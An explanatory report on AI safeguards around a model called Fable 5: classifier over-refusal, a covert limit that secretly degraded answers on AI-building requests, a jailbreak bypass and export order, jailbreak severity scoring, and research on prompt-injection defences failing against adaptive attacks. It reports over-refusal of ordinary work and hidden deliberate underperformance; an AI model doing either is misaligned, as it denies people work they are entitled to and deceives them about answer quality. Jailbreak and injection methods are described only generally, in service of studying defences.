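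Widening the margin gets expensive quickly. Suppose 100 out of 100 million exchanges are harmful, and a classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic catches 90 of them. It raises 50,000 flags, or about 560 for each harmful exchange caught. Widening the margin to flag 0.5% adds another 450,000 flags and perhaps catches nine more harmful exchanges, at 50,000 flags each. If H is $10,000 and each false positive costs $1, catching the first 90 is well worth it, but widening the margin to catch nine more isn't.

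Falling back to another model changes that result. If getting an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 loses the user less than 20 cents of value, even the last nine are worth it. This is the best argument for launching the way Anthropic did. A virologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 got roughly the same quality of answers as the day before, and a programmer got a better model weeks or months sooner than if Anthropic had waited for more precise classifiers.

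Anthropic said the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a false positive was even lower. But a session can contain many requests. If a typical session has 20, each equally likely to set off a classifier, a 5% rate per session works out to about 0.26% of requests, five times the rate in the first example.

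The fallbacks were also concentrated in a few fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI found Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Its overall score across the firm's tests fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

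The version that counts refusals as failures reflects how Fable 5 worked by default in other developers' products. Those developers got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's own apps switched automatically.

*Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* (The Executive Brief) reports that some people lost access to Fable 5 with their first message. It cites a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, had warned that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to the weaker model. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called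 the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Safeguards also reduced users' privacy. Anthropic required everyone to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its official evaluation on those terms.

### Limits that users couldn't see

The angriest complaints in the first days were about a safeguard that deliberately weakened Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models, without notifying the user. The model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, disclosed the safeguard. Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

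Hiding a safeguard may make it harder to circumvent, because an attacker who gets a refusal knows to try something else, while one who gets a poor answer may believe it is the best the model can do. But an honest user may believe the same, and spend a week following bad advice about a training run when a refusal would have let them go to another model. Once people know that a safeguard sometimes secretly makes a model's answers worse, they also have reason to suspect it whenever an answer is disappointing, even if the answer was just a mistake.

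Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions to the limits. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

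Ball's point is hard to dismiss because this safeguard restricted Anthropic's competitors, among others. A company gains little commercially by blocking help with weapons, but when it blocks help with building rival products, outsiders can't easily tell a safety measure from a business decision. Hiding the measure makes it even harder to tell.

Within two days of the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible, but it kept them in place. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

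### The bypass and the government order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

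The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company said the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, and that recalling a product over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

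The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Most of what is known about them comes from Anthropic, which says officials acted after learning of the bypass. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after the company had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The best case for the order comes from Anthropic's own statements. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Anthropic had said that models this capable were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and within days someone had found a flaw in its safeguards. An official who took the warning seriously had no quick way to know how bad the flaw was.

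Most of the critics Kahn quotes had other objections. Ball called the order "cartoonish" because it came from an administration that favoured selling advanced chips to China. Gary Marcus, who usually criticises AI companies, thought the order would drive Chinese-born researchers home and frighten investors. Others suspected a grudge, since Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

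Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* focuses on the form of the order. Commerce probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it privately tell a company it needs an export licence. It had used that power fairly often for computer chips bound for particular Chinese buyers, but never this broadly. Other developers also can't learn from a private order what they would have to do to avoid one.

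To restore access to the models, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. It succeeds in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

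If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the new classifier prevented almost no harm, and its main benefit was that the government let Fable 5 go back on sale. Users were still better off, because the suspension had deprived them of Fable 5 for about 19 days. At the original 5% fallback rate, it would have taken just over a year to lose as many sessions. In both cases they could use Opus 4.8 instead.

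But nearly all the evidence that the bypass was minor comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to say so. The government may have known something it didn't publish.

Many users thought the model was worse when it came back. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside testing group found that the model itself hadn't changed, and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

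### Grading a jailbreak by what it adds

The dispute over Amazon's report was partly about how to describe it. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and combines scores for four things:

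- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can't lower it, but they can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a level 1 jailbreak.

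If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and it gets a 0 overall, however broad, easy and well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let an AI model find Log4Shell that month, when nothing else could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

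This is the marginal value of a safeguard from the attacker's side, and it is the right measure for deciding how urgently to fix a particular weakness. It also suits Anthropic very well, because by the company's account Amazon's bypass added nothing to what other models offered, so it would presumably score 0.

A scale like this can also miss a danger that builds up gradually. Suppose four companies each release a model that can find a new class of software flaw. Each company can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing, because the other three models exist. All four jailbreaks score zero even though criminals can now do something they couldn't do a year earlier, so a government worried about the total danger would get no warning from the scores.

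The scale also doesn't measure how much a fix would disrupt honest users, so a developer has to weigh that separately. A level 1 jailbreak is worth closing if the fix wouldn't block anyone else. If the fix would interrupt thousands of programmers a day, the developer might do better to leave the jailbreak open and watch for people who use it.

### How Anthropic loosened the safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Harmful and useful work can look identical in biology. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A capable attacker can describe a dangerous project as ordinary research.

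On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the block. It had rewritten the rules that tell the classifier what to stop, describing harmless uses in detail and consulting experts inside and outside the company, and had then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks to a weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85% in the company's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or biology homework, but professional researchers still got a weaker model for virology, toxicology and the design of molecules.

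Two new versions of the model followed, each with looser safeguards.

| Date (2026) | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, which may look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
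| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

If these cuts compound, Fable 5.2 blocks about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch (15% of the original number, then 60% of that), and cybersecurity blocks have fallen to about 16% of their summer level. Both estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and may have counted them differently.

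A safeguard may block fewer requests because its classifier has got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which doesn't reduce safety, or because the developer has decided to accept some extra risk by allowing something it used to forbid. Both happened with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes the fall in cyber interventions partly to letting the model look for vulnerabilities, but it doesn't say how much of the fall this explains.

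Allowing it was reasonable because Anthropic had already said in its July draft rules that it wanted to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. As other models improve, fewer flaws meet that test.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The company had reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. These claims are reassuring but limited, because a classifier can resist jailbreaks as well as before and still let through harmful requests that it no longer covers. FAR.AI tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak in July, before any of this loosening, so someone would have to repeat the tests to know whether the result still holds.

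Anthropic's own test results show that safeguards still reduce performance for legitimate users. On a programming test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model, so the gap of about five points comes from the safeguards. paddo notes that the tasks had nothing to do with hacking, so the safeguards affect ordinary programmers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that by November the gap on a related test of scientific work was only 0.7 points, with Fable 5.2 at 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 at 75.3%. The tests are different, so this doesn't prove that the safeguards' effect on performance has fallen sevenfold, but it is consistent with the fall in blocks.

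Handing requests to an older fallback model also creates a security risk, because a model capable enough to satisfy legitimate users is of some use to attackers too. In Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, according to paddo.

### Letting verified users through

Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, the legitimate and routine work of attacking a company's systems, for pay, to report their weaknesses. A hired tester and a criminal can type exactly the same request, so no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, and the developer has to know who is asking.

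Under verified access, a user or organisation applies, the developer checks who they are and what they do, and those who pass get a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic runs one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. The cybersecurity programme has had three levels of access since October, so that security teams can apply for as much as their work requires, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI also vets security researchers for access to its less restricted models.

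This can work because harmful exchanges are so rare among vetted users. Suppose vetting reduces their share from one in a million to one in 100 million. A classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic would then raise 50,000 flags for each harmful exchange. Since vetting provides nearly all of the protection, the developer can switch off much of the classifier.

Verification can make an account worth stealing, because an attacker who gets into it gains abilities that would otherwise require an expensive jailbreak. The developer therefore needs to keep monitoring verified users' activity. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic keeps these users' data for 30 days by default. It is also introducing a system in which large customers store the records themselves and automated checks run where the records are stored.

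Vetting is also weakest against the attackers Anthropic worries about most in biology, which are well-resourced groups and states that disguise dangerous work as research. Unlike a lone extremist, a government can produce a real laboratory with real scientists.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by selling the results of a dangerous ability without giving customers direct access to it. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs. Enterprise customers can use it without joining the cybersecurity programme, but they can't direct the model to do whatever they like.

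Verification helps people least when they have trouble proving their identity or employer. Axios described AI companies as "kingmakers" that decide which defenders get the best tools, and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. By June, more than 200 companies and governments had it. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only certain US organisations could use it, so a hospital in Kenya or a bank in Brazil had to defend itself with weaker tools.

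Many important free software projects depend on a few volunteers, who have no security department to fill in the application. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits to organisations that fix flaws in such software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, and this should help some of these volunteers. A student who is teaching herself penetration testing and has no employer to vouch for her will probably still get the weaker model.

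## When does a weak safeguard mislead the people who rely on it?

A safeguard can also harm people it never blocks. If they believe it protects them more than it does, they may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Suppose a safeguard blocks a share b of the harm people face, and they respond by increasing the risks they take by a share r. Harm is then (1 − b) × (1 + r) times its original level, so people are worse off if r is greater than b / (1 − b).

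| Share of harm the safeguard blocks | Extra risk-taking that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

If a safeguard blocks 90% of harm, the people relying on it would have to take ten times as much risk to cancel out its benefit. If it blocks only 10%, taking about 11% more risk is enough. False reassurance is therefore mainly a problem with safeguards that are weak but look strong.

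Critics say weak safeguards mislead people in three ways. They argue that users take more risks because they feel protected, that developers release riskier products or put off real fixes, and that regulators and buyers accept the presence of a safeguard as proof that it works.

### Security theatre

*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines security theatre as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". Mother Jones' *security theater* (2009) quotes Schneier's example of guards who check photo ID in office buildings. He says nobody has explained to him how knowing that a visitor owns an ID card makes the building safer.

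But Schneier thinks reassurance sometimes has value. He describes a maternity ward that put electronic tags on babies' ankles to prevent abductions. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or roughly one in 375,000 births, while one baby in 145 died in infancy. The tags could prevent little harm, but they were cheap and helped mothers relax when staff took their babies away for tests. Tamper-resistant packaging on medicines similarly reassured the public after some widely reported poisonings in the 1980s. A poisoner could still get through the seal, but people had been far more frightened than the danger justified.

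A weak but visible safeguard can help people who overestimate a danger, but it can hurt people who underestimate it. Schneier thinks politicians and companies usually use security theatre in the harmful way, to avoid the hard work of making people safer.

A safeguard can go from helpful to harmful as the danger grows. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a report of a later talk, describes an audience member's objection that people may continue to feel safe after the facts have changed. For example, a website owner who installed a CAPTCHA in 2010 was right to think software would struggle with it, but that belief is now false.

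### Do users take more risks when they feel protected?

Researchers call this risk compensation. Under a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, each person has a preferred level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to return to it. If that were true, safety measures would achieve almost nothing unless they changed how much risk people preferred.

The idea became well known in 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety standards had failed because people drove more aggressively in safer cars. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, later work showed his results were wrong.

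Bicycle helmets are a good test of risk compensation, the idea that people take more risks when they feel protected, because cyclists know they are wearing one and can choose to ride faster. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen didn't support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. The best studies, which measured how the same cyclists rode with and without a helmet, were all among the 18.

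Both supportive studies came from one laboratory. In the better known one, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), people were told they were testing an eye tracker, which was attached to either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet wearers took more risks in a computer game about inflating a balloon. This result is strange, since a helmet offers no protection in a computer game, and it is weak evidence of how people ride.

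The evidence on face masks in the COVID-19 pandemic is more mixed. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence that masks made people more or less likely to follow other precautions. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask than from someone without one. In five of six field experiments, they kept the same distance or more. One of the laboratory studies also measured how far apart people normally stood, and its results suggest that people kept their usual distance from masked people and stood farther than usual from unmasked people.

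Some risk compensation probably happened. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after mask orders, and went to restaurants more. Whether this outweighed the masks' benefit is unclear. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* concludes that compensation was "at best partial".

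Risk compensation could be weaker or stronger with software than with helmets and masks. Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk homeostasis in information security*, apply four conditions for it from the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund. People must notice the measure, be personally affected by it, have a reason to change their behaviour, and be free to change it. Antivirus software mostly works out of sight, so it may fail the first condition. But people are bad at judging online risks, so those who do notice a safeguard may greatly overestimate how well it protects them.

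The few studies of antivirus software disagree. Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of paid antivirus products were more likely to report a security incident in the past year. The gap shrank by about seven percentage points with each year of use. He tried to correct for the possibility that people buy antivirus software because they have had trouble, and for the software alerting them to attacks they would otherwise miss, but such corrections are difficult with a single survey.

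*Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior* (Pearman, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) reports preliminary results from monitoring more than 200 people's computers for over a year. Antivirus users weren't significantly more likely to turn off system updates. They were more likely to have had a virus before, as we would expect if infections lead people to buy protection. One participant wanted antivirus software because of a habit of poking around on the internet. That could be risk compensation, or a sensible precaution by someone with risky habits.

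Feeling protected can also be useful. Renaud and Warkentin cite a study whose participants were more willing to use credit cards online because they knew their bank would refund fraudulent charges. Because the refund was real, the extra risk did them little harm.

Users probably take slightly more risk because of some software safeguards, but there is no good evidence that this usually cancels the benefit. The idea is also hard to apply to copy protection and anti-cheat software, which give an honest player little reason to behave dangerously. It is more plausible for AI, where a parent may leave a child alone with a chatbot because it refuses harmful requests.

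### Defences that looked strong because the tests were weak

A weak safeguard misleads developers only if they act on test results that overstate how well it works. There is a lot of evidence that some test results do overstate this.

In the 2010s, researchers were trying to protect image classifiers and similar systems against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and circumvented seven. Those seven had interfered with the standard method of finding adversarial examples, so tests found few of them even though they still existed. The three researchers found them by adapting their methods to each defence.

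The same thing happened with chatbots. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page to make an AI system act against its user. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the defences, the success rate was as low as 1% with a fixed set of known attacks and above 95% with adapted ones.

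The 12 defences may still stop some people, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how much effort it takes to bypass each one. But a developer who believed the original figures would have expected the defences to stop nearly everyone.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports the same gap in a different kind of test, on four systems that look for attacks in network traffic. The systems were almost perfect on known attacks and held up well when the researchers altered those attacks slightly, but they missed 24% to 77% of the traffic from types of attack they hadn't been trained on.

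Even if the attacks are strong, a developer who tests a model and its added guardrail together can credit the guardrail with refusals that the model would have made anyway. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines what share of refusals is due to the guardrail.

It is harder to show that inflated results lead to riskier releases. AI companies release more dangerous models because they have safeguards, and Anthropic was open about doing this with Fable 5. That is reasonable if the safeguards are as good as the company thinks. Suppose a new model without safeguards would cause ten times as much harm as the old one. If the company thinks its safeguards block 95% of that harm, it will expect the new model to cause half as much harm as the old one, but if they block only 50%, the new model will cause five times as much. No study seems to have measured how often developers make this mistake, but with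 such weak tests they could easily make it.

### When an obstacle replaces a fix

Some security specialists think that aiming only to make attacks harder encourages bad engineering. In Bishop Fox's *Cybersecurity Fatalism*, Dan Petro, a security tester, writes that "one good control is better than a hundred bad ones strapped together" and argues that people who believe everything is hackable buy obstacles when they could have solved the problem.

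Petro's example of a real solution is the one for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. Modern programming tools can keep what a visitor types separate from the commands, so the attack doesn't work. He complains that companies with other flaws in their websites often leave the faulty code alone, put a firewall in front of it to filter out suspicious requests, and call this defence in depth.

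Such a delay can be expensive. For example, rewriting the code might cost $100,000 and stop every attack of this kind, while a firewall costs $30,000 a year and stops 70%. A company that uses the firewall to put off the rewrite for three years spends $90,000, lets through 30% of the attacks during that time, and still has to pay for the rewrite. If it uses the firewall only for the two months the rewrite takes, it spends $5,000 to stop 70% of the attacks until the code is fixed.

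Petro says he has seen companies accept critical flaws this way far too often, but he gives no figures. His argument also depends on a real fix being available, as it was in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers built an automated attacker that learned from its failures and tried to extract secrets from AI systems with nine different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, so a developer who kept rewording the model's instructions would have been wasting time. The one that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

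Ordinary code can check for a secret because the developer knows what the secret is. This fix doesn't work for jailbreaks in general, because nobody can write down every dangerous answer about biology. There is also no complete way to stop pirates from copying a game that runs on their own computers. In those cases, an obstacle may be the best protection available.

### What regulators and buyers accept as proof

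A weak safeguard misleads regulators or buyers who can't judge its strength and so give credit for having one. There is little direct research on this. NSS Labs found that companies that multiplied the miss rates of their security products were overestimating their protection. In Microsoft's *How InfoSec Security Controls Create Vulnerability*, a security specialist describes organisations where meeting formal standards leaves staff too little time to study how an attacker could get in. He writes that successful defenders treat compliance as "necessary but not sufficient". This is informed opinion and doesn't establish how common the problem is.

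Some buyers may know that a safeguard is weak. Schneier points out that statistics about abductions wouldn't much help a hospital without ankle tags if it faced a jury and a weeping mother. The tags protect the hospital from a lawsuit whether or not they protect babies, so telling it the truth about them wouldn't change its decision to use them.

Even a test run honestly supports a narrower claim than people may assume. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a developer who accepts a 5% risk of being wrong must pass 299 such tests to claim a failure rate below 1%, 2,995 to claim one below 0.1%, and 29,956 to claim one below 0.01%. Current public benchmarks have at most 2,100 tests.

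Those numbers apply only to attacks like those tested, so the paper recommends that developers also report how much worse a model does against new kinds of attack. FAR.AI likewise warns that passing its jailbreak tests doesn't certify a model as safe.

### Labelling a safeguard honestly

A developer can keep a weak safeguard and mislead people less by telling them how much to expect from it. Microsoft has done this for Windows since 2018, in a public document that sorts protections by whether the company promises to fix them.

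A security boundary separates parts of a system that trust each other to different degrees, such as one user's files from another's. Microsoft intends to release a security update if someone finds a serious way across one. Defence-in-depth features make attacks harder but have known limits. One example is User Account Control, the window that asks for permission before a program changes the system. Another feature shuffles the locations of a program's data in memory so that an attacker can't predict them. Microsoft doesn't promise to fix bypasses of these features, although it may do so in a later version of Windows. It reasons that a bypass poses no direct danger by itself, because the attacker also needs a flaw in a real boundary or some other way in, such as tricking the user.

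The document also lists things that people commonly mistake for boundaries, including the division between a computer's administrator and the kernel. This matters for anti-cheat software because a player is usually the administrator of their own computer. A player who uses those powers to load a cheat into the kernel hasn't crossed a boundary that Microsoft promises to defend.

AI developers could publish something similar. A useful label would state how much effort it takes to bypass a safeguard for each kind of misuse, when this was tested, and whether the developer promises to fix new bypasses. "Experts needed seven hours for biology and ten minutes for other harmful content" is much more informative than "protected by advanced safeguards". However, attackers can also use this information to decide where to start. A developer could also use the label to excuse a weak safeguard, by calling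 it defence in depth instead of repairing it.

Labels are most likely to influence people who have time to read them and a decision to make, such as security researchers and professional buyers. Ordinary users may not notice them. Renaud and Warkentin describe research showing that people follow warnings less as they get used to a risk. They also describe an experiment in which participants ignored warnings because the laptop belonged to the researcher.

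*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warns people about risks while they use a chatbot. Participants came to see the chatbot's answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. Of the 32 people whose trust rating stayed the same, 19 said they had become more cautious or critical, though they may have overstated this because they were describing their own behaviour.

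Thirteen participants described the tool as a reminder, a check, a source of reassurance or a safety net. Relying on it in these ways could create the same problem, because a warning tool will miss some bad answers, and users may stop checking those it doesn't flag.

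## What happened when software makers removed protections that had stopped working?

Browser makers, Microsoft and OpenAI have all dropped or withheld safeguards that no longer worked well, and have published their reasons. They have published much less about what happened afterwards.

### Chrome's filter for malicious scripts

In cross-site scripting, or XSS, an attacker gets a malicious script to run on a website that its visitors trust. In one common form, the attacker hides the script in a link. A carelessly written website copies part of the link into the page it sends back, and the visitor's browser runs the script as if it were part of the website. The script may be able to read anything the visitor can see there, such as a bank balance.

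Google's Chrome browser had a filter called the XSS Auditor that looked for this copying. The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor* explains that it compared the browser's request with the page that came back. If the same script seemed to be in both, Chrome disabled the script or blocked the page. The filter didn't try to stop other kinds of XSS, such as scripts an attacker had already stored on the website.

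XSSAuditor's developers knew early on that attackers could bypass it. In *XSSAuditor should have fewer false negatives*, Barth (2011) recorded that the filter rarely blocked anything legitimate but missed a number of attacks. The developers eventually closed his report without fixing the problem.

On 15 July 2019, Google announced that it would remove the filter from Chrome. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave five reasons: the filter had many bypasses, it stopped some legitimate sites from working, Chrome had no good way to respond to an attack it detected, the filter leaked information from one site to another, and Google had found it difficult to fix all the leaks.

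Chrome could disable a suspicious script or block the whole page, but either response could help an attacker. If it disabled scripts, an attacker could trick it into disabling a harmless one that the website needed. If it blocked the page, an attacker could deliberately set off false alarms and use them to work out what was on a page that only the victim could see. According to Packt Hub, Google had already loosened the filter to disable scripts instead of blocking pages, but this wasn't enough.

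Packt Hub also quotes Eduardo Vela Nava, a Google security engineer, who wrote the year before the removal that "we haven't found any evidence the XSSAuditor stops any XSS". He added that Google was struggling to explain to web developers why they should fix their bugs when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack. This is one engineer's account, but he was describing Google's own attempts to get bugs fixed, so it is better evidence than most that a weak safeguard can delay real fixes.

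Few people objected in the public discussion. Mike West, who approved the removal, wrote "I wish we could have made this work", but thought the leaks justified removing the filter. The main complaint was about notice to web developers, whom Chrome usually warns before it removes a feature. In late August, three weeks after Google had disabled the filter, a colleague pointed out that nobody had created the usual public entry.

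Apple kept the same filter in its browser engine for two more years. In *Intent to Remove*, Fulgham (2021) concluded that the work of maintaining it far outweighed its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit". He named Content Security Policy as the modern alternative, which lets a website specify which scripts the browser may run, so the browser doesn't have to infer this. But it protects only websites that set it up properly, whereas Chrome had applied the Auditor to every site by default.

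Nobody seems to have published data on whether attacks increased after browsers removed the filters. Helme, whose company collected reports from these filters, saw the reports decline after Edge and Chrome dropped theirs. The filters produced those reports, so the decline doesn't show that attacks fell. Firefox never had a similar filter, so comparing Firefox and Chrome users before 2019 might have shown how much the Auditor helped. The best evidence that it helped little is that three browser makers gave up on the idea and none appears to have gone back to it.

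### Forced password changes

For decades, many employers made their staff choose a new password every one to three months, so that anyone who had stolen the old one would lose access.

In 2019 Microsoft removed the rule that passwords expire every 60 days from its security baseline, the Windows settings it recommends to organisations. Aaron Margosis, who announced the decision, called password expiry "an ancient and obsolete mitigation of very low value". He argued that a password nobody has stolen doesn't need changing, and that an organisation should change a stolen one immediately. Under a 60-day rule, a thief who steals a password at a random moment can use it for 30 days on average, which is plenty of time to do damage.

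Changing a stolen password may not shut the thief out. Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied more than 7,700 old accounts at the University of North Carolina, where people had to change their passwords every three months. Many had made a small, predictable change, such as adding one to a number. The researchers wrote a program that guessed a person's new password from the old one. For 17% of accounts, it needed fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on an ordinary login page. An attacker with a stolen file of scrambled passwords can make far more guesses, and in that situation the program found 41% of the new passwords within seconds.

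The researchers could study only passwords they had cracked, so their sample probably contained too many weak ones. The first figure also means that a forced change would have kept a thief limited to a few guesses out of 83% of the accounts. Expiry therefore gave some protection, but much less than the people enforcing it assumed.

It also does fairly little against someone who doesn't know the old password. Suppose an attacker can try every likely password in a year, and so is certain to succeed if the user never changes it. If the user picks an entirely new password every three months, the attacker has a 25% chance each time, and the chance of succeeding at least once in the year is

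1 − 0.75^4 = 68%

The user must learn four passwords to cut the risk by about a third. A single password chosen from ten times as many possibilities would cut it by 90%.

Margosis argued that organisations with no other way to limit how long a thief can use a password gained little from expiry anyway. He recommended lists of banned passwords, a second proof of identity at login, and monitoring for suspicious logins. Microsoft couldn't include these in its baseline, so an organisation could follow the new baseline and drop expiry without replacing it.

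Margosis also gave a reason related to audits. Auditors often counted how many of an organisation's settings differed from the baseline, so an organisation with much better protections could score worse for not making people change their passwords regularly. Microsoft had been causing this problem by recommending password expiry, and could fix it by making no recommendation about expiry.

The US standards agency, NIST, has since gone further. Its 2017 guidelines said that organisations "should not" require regular password changes. The 2025 revision of SP 800-63B changed this to "shall not", the wording NIST uses for requirements. Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has obtained the password. They must also check passwords against a list of common or leaked ones, and require at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection.

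Version 4 of the payment card industry's security standard still requires companies that rely on passwords alone to change them every 90 days, unless they continuously assess the risk to each account. Neither Microsoft nor NIST seems to have published figures on the number of account break-ins before and after organisations dropped password expiry.

### OpenAI's detector of AI-written text

In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a free tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the tool caught 26% of AI-written text in a test and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text.

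At those rates, if a teacher checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, the tool would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the 900 honest ones. About three-quarters of the students it flagged would have done nothing wrong. The rates come from what OpenAI called a "challenge set", and the tool may have done better or worse on ordinary essays.

OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, that it worked much worse in languages other than English, and that people could evade it by editing the text. The company told people not to rely on the tool as their main evidence, and said it was releasing it partly to learn whether such an imperfect tool was useful.

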